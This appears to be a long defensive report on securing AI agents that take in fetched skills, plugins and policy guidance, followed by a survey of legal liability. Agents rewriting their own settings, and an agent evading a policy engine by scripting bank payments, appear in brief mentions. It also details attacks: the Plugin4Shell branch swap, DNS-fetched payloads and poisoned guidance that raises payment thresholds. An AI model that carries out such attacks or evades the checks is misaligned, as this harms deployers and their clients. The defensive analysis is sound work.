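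The hash check catches a damaged download or a skill that somebody changed without updating the index. It doesn't help if an attacker controls the whole site, because the attacker can write a new hash into the index. A harness could still detect the change by comparing the new hash with the one it stored after the last review. The index entries include no signature, expiry date or version number for the skill, so a replayed old index with a matching old skill would pass the check for a new user.

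A separate proposal restricts where a skill can come from. A March 2026 Internet-Draft from the IETF (2026), the body that develops Internet standards, gives each skill a "trust root", such as an organisation's GitHub address. An agent must reject a skill whose address doesn't begin with its trust root. This would block a link that had been changed to point to another account. But it wouldn't protect against the account takeovers that Holzbauer and colleagues found possible, because the skill's address stays the same.

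Molecule AI, a small vendor, plans to have plugin authors sign their tool definitions, and to reject a connection if a definition has changed since the last verified session. For now, it advises users to inspect each plugin's description file. It is unclear how many skills elsewhere carry signatures or hashes, or how many agents check them. The major skill marketplaces don't require a security review before publication, according to Li, Wu and colleagues, so a skill with a correct hash may never have been examined.

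Plugins can bundle skills with scripts and connections to tools. A marketplace can already pin a plugin by listing it with a commit hash, the 40-character name that Git gives to one exact state of a project, but some plugins have no pin. In August, Red Hat (2026) warned that updates to Claude Code plugins carried "no version pinning, no content hash", so a user who reinstalled one got its author's latest version. Red Hat was probably describing plugins whose marketplaces hadn't pinned them. In September, pinned plugins turned out to be unsafe too.

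### Plugin4Shell

On 17 September 2026, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman of Air Security, the company behind the survey of external links in skills, published *Plugin4Shell*, which describes a flaw in how agents install pinned plugins. It reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version from Git but never verified that they had received it.

The attacker first needs control of the plugin's repository. One way to get it is to publish a harmless plugin and make it malicious later. AIR had earlier built a skill that spread to more than 26,000 agents. The other way is to take over a repository that people already trust. AIR reports that 925 skills in use, reaching 134,000 agents, had been hijacked this way.

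Once in control, the attacker creates a branch (a named line of development in a project) with the same 40-character name as the pinned version, puts malicious code in it, and makes it the project's default. When the agent asks for that name, Git finds both the reviewed version and the branch, and uses the branch. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the agent then reports a clean install of the pinned version. The attacker doesn't have to break the hash function, because the agent never checks the files against the hash. Gemini CLI fetched the right version first, but a branch with a different special name could divert the next step.

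Suppose the invoice guide came as a pinned plugin. The owner could have read the reviewed version, which set a $100 threshold, and seen the correct hash in the marketplace, but still have received the attacker's version, which set the threshold at $10,000.

The swap can reach already installed plugins without any action by the user. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. ("RCE" is remote code execution, which means running an attacker's code on somebody else's machine.) When a marketplace approves a new version and moves the pin, the agent repeats the same unchecked step. An attacker could therefore submit a harmless update, wait for approval and then create the branch.

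The attack also needs a hosting service that allows such branch names. GitHub rejects them, but Bitbucket and privately run Git servers accept them. A marketplace that accepted only plugins hosted on GitHub would block the main version of the attack, but not the version on Gemini CLI. AIR concludes that only a change to the agents themselves can fully fix the vulnerability.

The fix is a small check after Git places the files in the folder. The agent looks up which version is actually there and stops if it isn't the pinned one. AIR found the flaw in May and told all four companies in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account of their responses with the companies' own release notes on 27 September.

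| Agent | Fix | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | The list of changes includes it |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No entry about checking the installed version |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring it for most users |

GitHub responded that its platform already blocks branches named like commit hashes, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. The researchers replied that Copilot also installs plugins from other hosts. Their argument is stronger, because a user who pins a plugin expects the pin to hold wherever the plugin is hosted. Google told AIR on 4 August that it wouldn't patch Gemini CLI, and it directs users to its newer agent, Antigravity. According to Help Net Security, Antigravity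 was built without the plugin pinning that the attack exploits. That removes this flaw but may leave users without a way to keep a plugin at a reviewed version.

Companies track vulnerabilities by a standard identifier called a CVE number, and Digital Matters found none for this flaw. Many security tools search for outdated software by CVE number, so they may not warn a company that still runs an old version of Claude Code. The release notes didn't mention the flaw either, so an administrator who read them would have seen no security reason to update.

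AIR demonstrated the attack on all four agents, and Help Net Security's report doesn't mention criminals using it. AIR sells its own marketplace and says that marketplace's customers were unaffected. AIR's claim to have found the first supply-chain vulnerability among AI agents is doubtful, because Noma had disclosed the flaw in Context7 seven months earlier. But the claim that a check was missing is well supported, because OpenAI's list of changes describes adding it.

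A deployer can add a similar check outside the agent. samy-blog describes Seal, a personal project that records the hash of every file in a plugin after the user has reviewed it. Before each load, the agent's software hashes the files again and flags or blocks the plugin if anything has changed. The check doesn't rely on Git's names, so it would catch a later swap like Plugin4Shell's. It would also flag every legitimate update, and someone would have to review each one.

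### When the harmful part isn't in the files

A hash can reveal changes only to the files it was computed from. In the June 2026 demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI, a software project's error message contained a setup command. The command started a script that ran text from a record in DNS, the Internet's directory of addresses. Help Net Security reports that this gave the attacker control of the machine with the developer's privileges. The attacker could change the record at any time without changing the project's files, so the hash of every file would still have matched and a signature on the project would still have been valid.

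The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification* notes that the project contained the script that fetched the attack code, but not the attack code itself. A careful reviewer could have rejected the script simply because it ran text that nobody had seen.

0DIN recommends that agents show users what a command will execute. This would help only if the agent ran the same copy it had shown. If it fetched the text once to display it and again to run it, an attacker could send something harmless the first time.

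A pinned guide has the same weakness if it links to a page that isn't pinned. Suppose version 8 of the invoice guide has the agent look up the current threshold on the publisher's website. On the day of the owner's review, the page lists $100. A month later, somebody changes it to $10,000. The guide's hash, signature and version number are still correct, and the agent raises the limit. This arrangement is common, since about one skill in eight refers to outside instructions that Air Security considers untrusted.

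The publisher can close the gap by putting the linked page in the targets file with its own hash. If the publisher doesn't, the firm can save a copy of the page, pin that, and have the harness refuse to fetch anything else while the agent is configuring itself. Either way, the threshold can change only when somebody signs or reviews a new version. That is slower than editing a web page, but payment thresholds rarely need to change within the hour. Exchange rates and lists of newly reported fraudulent accounts do need to change that quickly, so a firm that wants its agent to use them has to accept some unpinned text.

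## Limits that fetched guidance cannot loosen

Some mistakes will get past every check described so far. The publisher's editor can sign a page that mistakenly says $10,000, and the agent can misread a correct page. The owner of the invoice firm can limit the damage by setting the payment software to hold any payment above $1,000 until she approves it. The software applies this rule to every payment, whatever the agent has read.

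A baseline policy is a set of limits that fetched guidance cannot loosen. The deployer chooses them, and software outside the model enforces them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares fetched instructions to the scripts that a web page loads from other sites. Browsers run those scripts but have long enforced similar limits on what they can reach, so a bad script does limited harm.

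### Checking each action outside the model

The software that enforces a baseline policy is often called a policy engine, and it sits between the agent and its tools. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, built a prototype that handles each action in three steps:

1. It intercepts the agent's call to a tool and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource, such as (invoice agent, pay, invoice 118).
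2. It looks up the rules that apply.
3. It either lets the call go ahead or returns a refusal to the agent.

The model plays no part in deciding whether to allow a call. The call is refused if the engine crashes, takes too long or finds no matching rule. In preliminary measurements on one machine, a check took less than 10 milliseconds. Joshi and colleagues also cite advice from the US agencies CISA and NSA and their foreign partners to check policy at every call, not only when the agent starts.

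*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that a rule in the system prompt makes a forbidden action less likely but doesn't stop the agent from taking it. If a model refuses correctly 99% of the time, an attacker can still look for the 1% of cases where it fails.

The engine protects the firm only if the agent has no other route to the bank. An agent that can run code and has the bank login could write a script that pays an invoice directly, and the engine would never receive the call. The owner should therefore give the login to the payment software and not to the agent. Kaptein and colleagues accept that their design assumes the agent stays inside the governed environment and can't prove that it does.

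### The tighten-only rule

With a baseline alone, the owner would get no benefit from the guide. The tighten-only rule lets her use it safely by allowing fetched guidance to add restrictions to the baseline policy but never remove any. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) states the same requirement: "adding governance context should never widen what an agent is allowed to do".

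For a list of permitted actions, the harness keeps only those that appear on both lists:

permitted actions = baseline's permitted actions ∩ guidance's permitted actions

For the amount above which a payment needs approval, the lower figure wins:

threshold in force = min(baseline threshold, guidance threshold)

The table applies this to the firm's ten genuine invoices from earlier, which ranged from $45 to $2,400, and the false one for $9,500.

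| Threshold in the guidance | Threshold in force | Genuine invoices held | False invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | 1 of 10 | Held |
| $500 | $500 | 3 of 10 | Held |
| $1,000,000 (poisoned) | $1,000 | 1 of 10 | Held |
| $0 | $0 | 10 of 10 | Held |

The poisoned figure has no effect, whether or not the harness detects the attack. A false invoice for $950 would still go through in the first and third rows, so the baseline should also cap the day's total.

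For some settings, the higher number is stricter. If the firm waits some days before it pays a new supplier, a longer wait is stricter, so the harness has to take the maximum. Somebody has to record in advance whether a higher or lower number is stricter for each setting. Advice such as "be careful with new suppliers" has no number to compare, so it can only reach the model as text, but the baseline still applies to whatever the agent then does.

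Several designs combine limits this way. In *AgentKernel* (2026), the developer, the operator and the running system each set a boundary, and the agent may do only what all of them allow. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes Progent as a system that needs approval to widen a policy but not to narrow it. The invoice firm could do the same, so that a guide recommending $1,500 would lead to a question for the owner instead of a silent refusal.

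Existing products apply the tighten-only rule only to some settings. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* says that an administrator's command rules for Codex can require a prompt or forbid a command but can't allow one, and that the most restrictive decision wins. Anthropic's *Managed settings* says that Claude Code applies the lowest cap on the model's effort that any administrator or developer has set. For most other settings, it uses the value from the highest-ranked source, even when a lower-ranked source is stricter. An optional merge mode does the opposite of the tighten-only rule by combining the lists of permitted actions from several sources. Anthropic advises using this mode only when administrators control every source.

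The harness should also compare guidance with the owner's baseline each time, rather than with the last result. Suppose version 8 of the guide lowers the threshold to $100 and version 9 returns it to $500 after a wave of fraud ends. If the harness had saved $100 as the new baseline, the threshold could never rise again without the owner. Comparing version 9 with the owner's $1,000 baseline gives $500. The baseline only guarantees that the threshold never exceeds $1,000, so an attacker who replays an old version of the guide can also raise it from $100 to $500. The firm therefore still needs the version and expiry checks.

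### Guidance that stops the work

The tighten-only rule allows a $0 threshold and an empty list of approved suppliers. Either would stop the agent from paying anyone on its own. An attacker might introduce one of these settings to harm the firm, or a publisher might introduce one through a typo.

Too much caution can also weaken the owner's checks. If every $45 bill needs her approval, she may start approving them without reading, as Anthropic's testers seemed to do after a long series of requests.

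One remedy is a floor, below which guidance can't push the threshold until the owner agrees:

threshold in force = max(floor, min(baseline threshold, guidance threshold))

With a floor of $100, guidance that recommends a $0 threshold results in a $100 threshold and a message to the owner. The agent would hold six of the ten genuine invoices, which is a nuisance, but the other four would still be paid. The drawback is that if the publisher had a good reason to recommend holding every payment that day, the firm would keep paying bills under $100 until the owner read the message.

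Many mild restrictions can also add up. In Kaptein and colleagues' framework, each rule gives the probability that an action violates it, and the engine combines the results:

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If ten rules each give a 5% probability, v is about 40%. An engine set to block anything above 30% would refuse an action that is not very risky under any single rule. This could happen to a firm that follows several guides at once, even if each guide is reasonable.

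### Guidance that adds a duty

Guidance can also tell an agent to do something new. A guide might recommend sending the payment log to an outside auditor every night, or backing up invoices to a given address. Either step looks like extra protection and raises no limit, so a harness that checks only limits would accept it. If the address belongs to an attacker, the firm sends the attacker its suppliers' names, payment amounts and account numbers every night.

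Joshi and colleagues distinguish obligations, which are things an agent must do, from permissions and prohibitions. In their example, an agent that installs software must then notify the head of security. The tighten-only rule is safe for prohibitions because a false one can at worst stop work. A false obligation makes the agent act, so each new one needs separate approval. Before approving one, the owner would want to know what data leaves the firm, who receives it and how often. She might agree to send a monthly total to her accountant but refuse to send the full log to an address she doesn't recognise.

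The baseline can catch some of these cases on its own, because the policy engine checks attempts to send files. If the baseline allows the log to go only to the owner and the accountant, the engine blocks sending it to the attacker's address. A general limit on email would work less well, since the agent has to write to new suppliers.

Claude Code already requires user approval for some settings that add actions, but not for some that only restrict, even when they come from the company's own administrator. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, a user in an interactive session must approve any new address for usage data and any hook, which is a command that runs automatically at set points, such as an audit script after every file edit. Turning usage reporting off needs no approval, and neither does a set of sandbox credential rules that only deny access. In a non-interactive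 run, Claude Code can't show the approval request and applies the settings for that run anyway. An agent that pays invoices overnight would probably run that way, so it would need the approval beforehand.

Removing a duty counts as loosening. If the baseline requires a payment log, guidance to switch it off to save disk space has no effect. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* adds that approval and evidence duties should carry over when one agent passes work to another, so that delegation can't remove them. This is sensible for genuine duties, but it would also spread a false duty to every agent in the chain.

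### ai-safety.txt

*The ai-safety.txt Domain AI Safety Declaration* (Fane, 2026) proposes that websites publish a small text file at a fixed address for agents to read before they process a site's pages. The file has six optional fields. Three are true-or-false claims: that the site's operator wrote or reviewed the content and means no harm, that the content has been hardened against prompt injection, and that people and agents see the same pages. The other three give a security contact, a link to outside verification, and the date of the last check.

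A malicious site can make all these claims as easily as an honest one. The draft therefore tells agents to treat them as hints and states that an agent "MUST NOT relax its own defenses solely because a domain claims a favorable posture". If the file is missing or unreadable, the agent must act as if the site had declared nothing.

The word "solely" makes this weaker than the tighten-only rule, because an agent could still relax its defences if an outside verifier it trusted confirmed the claim. Under a tighten-only rule, the agent could respond to that confirmation by dropping some precautions it had added itself, but it could never go below the deployer's baseline.

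Even the main field, "AI-Safe", is easy to misread. The first version, dated 6 July 2026, defined "AI-Safe: true" as a claim that the content was safe for agents. The second, later that month, redefined it as a claim about authorship and intent. A site may now use it while publishing real attack text as research, as long as it also declares that its content isn't protected against injection. An agent that read only the "AI-Safe" field would wrongly conclude that such content was safe.

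The file is most useful when it makes an agent more careful, such as when a site claims to show everyone the same pages but testing shows that it doesn't. Attackers have little reason to publish an unfavourable declaration, so the claims alone will rarely expose them. Fane submitted the proposal to the IETF as an individual, and the IETF hasn't adopted it as a standard. The second version expires on 23 January 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

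### Measured results

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) report the most detailed test of limits outside the model. They ran OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with working test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The 169 attacks reached the agent through seven channels, including emails, local documents and group chats. The attackers' goals included transferring cryptocurrency and switching off the firewall and automatic security updates. One type of attack posed as a policy update that temporarily allowed the harmful action, much as poisoned guidance would.

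Without the added defence, the attacks succeeded in 10.7% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three other models fell in between. All 15 group-chat attacks worked on every model, partly because OpenClaw's harness gave messages from group members the same role as the user's own.

The team then added two layers of defence to the agent running on GPT-5.3-Codex. The first searched incoming text for typical attack phrases. The second checked each tool call against fixed rules and allowed it, blocked it or sent it to a person. The team wrote seven of these rules for this machine, covering things like wallet credentials. Successful attacks fell from 46 to 0.

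To measure how disruptive the defence is, Zhao and colleagues gave the defended agent 123 ordinary tasks. Of the agent's 899 tool calls, the defence sent eight to a person and blocked one. It therefore interrupted 1% of calls, far fewer than if a user had to approve every action. This doesn't show whether the agent completed fewer tasks with the defence than without it.

The finding that none of the 169 attacks succeeded calls for caution, because the team wrote its rules with these attacks in mind, tested the defence on one model, and didn't have an attacker adapt to it. Even against the same kinds of attack, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.8%. The defence also counts as successful when it sends a harmful call to a person, who might approve it. The special rules didn't cover many of the tools used in the ordinary tasks, so a firm with more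 sensitive systems should expect more interruptions. Still, the result is much better than the modest protection that Fujinuma and colleagues got from a written policy in the system prompt, though they tested a different model and different attacks.

Checks on an agent's actions sometimes help it finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) put small programs in front of an agent's tools to check each call against the rules and the state of a database. Some of the actions they blocked would have corrupted the database unnoticed and made the task impossible to finish, so the checks could raise the share of tasks the agent completed. An invoice agent might benefit in the same way if a check stopped it from marking the wrong bill as paid.

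### Keeping the baseline out of the agent's reach

A baseline offers no protection if the agent can edit it. Claude Code and Codex both let an administrator put managed settings in a system folder, where they take priority over user and project settings. An agent running under an ordinary account normally can't write to that folder. If someone sets a forbidden value in Codex's ordinary settings, Codex uses a permitted one instead and notifies the user.

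An administrator can give Codex a list of approved tool servers, and Codex then disables any server whose name and identity don't match an entry. This setting might have blocked the attack that Forever Security found, in which a planted file led Codex to add an attacker's tool server to its own configuration.

Fetching these settings from the vendor's servers is more convenient but less secure. Anthropic warns that its server-managed settings are "not a security boundary", because a user on an unmanaged computer can bypass them without administrator rights. An agent with the same access could presumably bypass them too. Anthropic recommends settings that the operating system protects on the device.

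Kaptein and colleagues add a check for changes to the agent itself. When the deployer approves an agent, the policy engine stores a hash of its definition, including its prompts and tools. At the start of every task, the engine recomputes the hash and blocks the agent from starting if it has changed. If the invoice agent had rewritten its own instructions overnight, as some agents have done with their settings, the engine would block its next task.

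Legitimate changes alter the hash too, so somebody has to approve each new definition. A firm that includes fetched guidance in the definition would need a new approval for each version of the guide, or it could leave the guidance out and rely on the tighten-only rule. The check happens only at the start, so it would miss an agent that changed itself halfway through a task. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiment, and all three are affiliated with Kyvvu, which is developing a policy engine.

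### Trying a limit before enforcing it

Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new policy in flag-only mode, in which the engine records what it would have blocked but lets the agent continue. The invoice firm could replay last month's invoices against each new version of the guide. If a new version changed the limit to $0, the replay would immediately show ten held payments instead of one. A replay can't test the limit against kinds of fraud the firm hasn't seen, so the firm should add some false invoices of its own.

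It is reasonable to trial a new restriction by only flagging violations, but the old limits should stay in force during the trial. Otherwise, the trial loosens the agent's safety limits.

A company with hundreds of agents can enforce the limit on a few before the rest. Anthropic suggests checking a managed settings file on one machine first, and OpenAI lets administrators set different requirements for different groups. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether its server-managed settings can differ between groups, so an administrator should test this before relying on it for a staged release. Companies can avoid the question by putting different settings files on different machines.

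### When guidance can't be fetched

If the harness can't fetch the guide, it should keep the last accepted one until it expires. Using the baseline alone would be simpler, but it could loosen the limit. For example, if the last accepted guide had lowered the threshold from the baseline's $1,000 to $500, an attacker could raise it back to $1,000 by blocking the connection. Once the guide expires, the firm has to choose between holding every payment and accepting the baseline's higher limit.

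Vendors face the same choice when Claude Code or Codex can't fetch an organisation's settings. The table shows each tool's documented behaviour as of November 2026 for Claude Code and June 2026 for Codex, which may have changed since.

| Software | With a valid saved copy | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, default | Uses most of the saved settings | Runs without the fetched settings |
| Claude Code, strict option | Refuses to start | Refuses to start |
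| Codex | Uses the saved requirements | Runs without the fetched requirements |

In all these cases, settings stored on the device still apply. Anthropic can also require the settings for some business accounts, whatever option the administrator has chosen. Without the strict option, an agent in a new Claude Code session may work briefly before its settings arrive.

A failure of the policy engine is more serious than a missing guide because it leaves nothing to enforce the baseline. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the engine should block all actions by default if regulation requires its guarantees. A day of late payments would probably harm the invoice firm less than a day without limits. But if an agent's job is to shut off a leaking valve, blocking it could do more harm than letting it act.

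### What fixed rules miss

The main objection to a baseline is that the right limit depends on the situation. The firm's agent would hold a $2,400 bill that the same supplier sends every month, but pay a $900 invoice from a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this problem is worse for agents than for ordinary software. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's purpose changes with each request, and the user may leave much unsaid.

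The rules can take some context into account. The policy engine can record the agent's earlier actions and hold any payment to an account that changed in the past month. It can also block an email to an outsider after the agent has read confidential data, even though each step would be fine alone. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026), each piece of data the agent reads can only tighten the limits for the rest of the session.

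Other rules need a judgement that software can't make reliably. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives the example of whether a message contains personal information, which only a fallible judge can assess. Whether an invoice is genuine is a similar question. In *ActGov* (2026), a model answers narrow questions, such as where a value in a tool call came from, and fixed rules determine the final decision. A wrong answer can still lead to a wrong decision, but the agent can use only the tools its task requires.

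A policy can also be tailored to the task, as in *Sapien* (2026), which generates one from the user's request and enforces it across the agent's later calls. If the owner asked the agent to pay this month's bill from one supplier, such a policy could forbid payments to anyone else, however small. The generated policy might be too permissive, so it should be subject to a limit that it can't loosen. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a limit declared by the user, with narrower permissions within it that vary with the circumstances.

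Choosing the baseline threshold is the harder problem for the invoice firm, because the tighten-only rule requires the owner to set it before a guide can help her. But she only has to decide how much she could afford to lose on one bad invoice, which she can judge from her bank balance. The guide can then help her find a better, lower figure. If her baseline turns out to be too low, she will have to raise it herself, because no guide can.

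## Who answers for the resulting settings

Suppose the invoice firm had no baseline policy, and its agent took a $10,000 approval threshold from a guide. The agent then paid the false $9,500 invoice without asking, and the bank couldn't recover the money. The firm bears this loss unless the owner can show that someone else has a legal duty to compensate it. That will be hard, because most parties who influenced the threshold disclaim responsibility for it, and the EU's new liability rules for software don't cover a business's purely financial loss.

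### What each party controls

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Publisher | The text of the guide, its versions, and how quickly mistakes are corrected |
| Hosting service or marketplace | Who can publish, what its scanners look for, and when it removes a text |
| Harness vendor | The rank that fetched text receives, and whether a changed setting needs approval |
| Model developer | How the model tends to read a phrase such as "large payments" |
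| Deployer | The choice of guide, the baseline policy, and the agent's access to the bank |
| User | The request to the agent, and any approvals |

The owner of the invoice firm is both deployer and user, but in a larger company, the user might be a clerk who did not choose the guide.

Free software licences usually disclaim almost all warranties and liability. OpenClaw uses the MIT License, which supplies the software "as is", "without warranty of any kind", and excludes its authors' liability for any damages. Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use the Apache License 2.0, which has similar wording. Contracts for paid services often cap the seller's liability.

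Some publishers and hosts also disclaim responsibility. SlowMist says it is not liable if an agent misreads its guide, and GitHub and Cursor told Pillar Security that users were responsible for the rules files they accepted. AgentRisk has no disclaimer on the May copy of its front page, where it promises that agents check each submission for accuracy. That promise could help a claimant more than the lack of a disclaimer, because it gives readers a reason to rely on the records.

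A disclaimer doesn't always work. It may not bind someone who never agreed to it, and some laws override it.

### Why the deployer usually answers first

The owner's position is worse if the $9,500 the agent sent to the fraudster belonged to somebody else, such as a client whose bills her firm pays. The client has a contract with the firm and has probably never heard of the guide, so the client will claim against the firm.

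Blaming the agent is unlikely to help her. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, didn't allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the wrong information came from the airline's own website, not from an outside publisher. But a client of the invoice firm could similarly argue that the firm is responsible because it chose the agent and put it to work.

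California has written a similar rule into law. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the loss, whether it was foreseeable, and how much of the fault was theirs. The owner could therefore argue that an attacker had altered the guide, but not that the agent chose the threshold by itself. AB 316 only removes a defence, so the client would still have to prove the claim, for instance by showing that a careful firm would have set its own limit.

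Singapore's approach also starts with the deployer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, "remain accountable for the agents' actions". IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. The framework recommends practices, so breaking it doesn't by itself give anyone a right to compensation.

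Its categories of parties range from model developers through platform, tool and system providers to deployers and end users. It has no separate category for someone who publishes guidance that an agent applies. The closest is the tool provider, which could include a documentation server but hardly a checklist on a web page.

IMDA recommends that deployers settle in their contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and reconsider whether they can accept the risk if gaps remain. This is good advice for a bank that buys an agent from a vendor, but it helps the invoice firm less because the owner has no contract with the publisher of a free guide and no bargaining power over the harness vendor.

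The framework's advice on changes is more useful to her. Small changes to an agent's prompts can get a light review, but changes to its autonomy may need a full one. A higher approval threshold gives the agent more autonomy, so on this advice a person should review it before it takes effect. Two companies in the framework's case studies go further:

- Dayos, which sells business automation, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The agent resets passwords without an engineer's involvement, but it never changes permissions or security settings.
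- Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its payroll. The human resources director declares a ceiling for the bank transfer before each monthly run, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the authorised limits.

Neither case study gives the number of errors these rules prevented. But both companies can name the person who set the limit, while the owner of the invoice firm can't if her agent chose it.

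### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider of an AI system, who develops it or has it developed and supplies it under their own name, from the deployer, who uses it at work. Most of the deployer's duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 26 requires deployers of such systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider.

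These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

Paying suppliers isn't a listed use, so the invoice agent probably falls outside these duties. A deployer bound by Article 26 has to follow the provider's instructions, so if they require approval for certain actions, the deployer has to keep that requirement even if an outside guide recommends dropping it.

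Under Article 25, a deployer also becomes a provider, with much heavier duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Setting a new payment threshold does none of these. But if the owner told her agent to apply a guide to recruitment and it began to rank job applicants, her firm might count as the provider of a high-risk system even though it never meant to build one.

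For systems that are already high-risk, responsibility depends mainly on whether the provider planned for the change. The Act defines a substantial modification partly as one that the provider didn't foresee in its initial assessment. A provider that lets its agent configure itself within stated limits could include those limits in the assessment. If the agent follows a web page's advice and changes its settings beyond those limits, its deployer could take on the provider's duties.

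### Product liability for software in the EU

The AI Act sets out what companies must do, and product liability law determines who compensates an injured person. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage that defective products cause, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's machine or in the cloud, and a company that develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

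The Directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the wording in May from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Software that reached the market earlier stays under the 1985 rules. Software that is substantially modified counts as newly placed on the market, even if the change comes through an update or an AI system's continuous learning.

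#### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use it, whether it can acquire new features after sale, and how other products may affect it. A warning doesn't make a defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

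These rules suit a claim against a harness vendor better than one against a guide's publisher. Vendors can foresee that users will tell agents to apply advice from the web, so a claimant could argue that a harness is defective if it lets a web page remove a safety limit without anyone's approval. The vendor couldn't reduce its liability by blaming an attacker, since the Directive doesn't reduce liability when a third party contributed to the damage. The vendor could reduce its liability if the injured person was at fault, for example by neglecting to install an update.

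The Directive also lets manufacturers avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the particular company knew. This defence would therefore be weak for prompt injection, which researchers have demonstrated many times.

#### Updates and outside services

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product left their hands. They lose this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a connected service within their control. They also lose it if the defect was the lack of a necessary security update that they could have supplied, even though the Directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates. This rule might apply to Google, which decided not to patch the plugin flaw in Gemini CLI, if a version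 covered by the Directive caused a type of damage it covers.

A harness vendor could also be responsible for a guidance feed that somebody else writes. The Directive treats a digital service as a component if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it, as with live traffic data in a navigation system. If a vendor advertised an agent that configures its own safety settings from a particular feed, the feed might qualify as a component, which would make the vendor liable for its defects. But a vendor doesn't take on this responsibility merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending a brand or failing to forbid one. A vendor whose harness loads whatever AGENTS.md file it finds is therefore unlikely to be liable for the file's contents.

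#### Free software and marketplaces

The Directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a skill is therefore safe from claims under it, but a company that builds the same skill into a product it sells is liable for the skill's defects.

The exemption is less certain for a security company that gives away a guide or a skill. A free product can still be part of a commercial activity, and a court might see the giveaway as advertising for the company's other services. Collecting users' personal data in exchange would also make the supply commercial, unless the company used the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

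Online marketplaces face little liability under the Directive. A platform that merely connects buyers and sellers is liable only if it presents the product in a way that makes an average consumer think the platform supplies it. Even then, it can avoid liability by naming a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

#### Disclaimers and national law

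Under the Directive, no contract can limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, so the "as is" clause in a licence has no effect on such a claim. The clause may still affect other claims, such as those for breach of contract or negligence, which a business would need to bring to recover a financial loss.

The Directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries were late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known progress. Germany has since finished too, publishing its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). In Austria, the public consultation ended on 12 November, and Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026)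 found no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

The national laws also differ on some points. According to an August 2026 update to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), Finland's draft has no defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany's keeps it. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden may also make it easier for claimants to rely on the presumptions that help them when a case is too technical to prove. It is unclear whether the Directive allows this.

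### Whether guidance is more like a book or a chart

All of this concerns software, but a guide is text, and the Directive states that information isn't a product. Its examples of information are the contents of media files and e-books, and "the mere source code of software". Anyone bringing a claim against the publisher would therefore have to show that guidance for agents is more than information.

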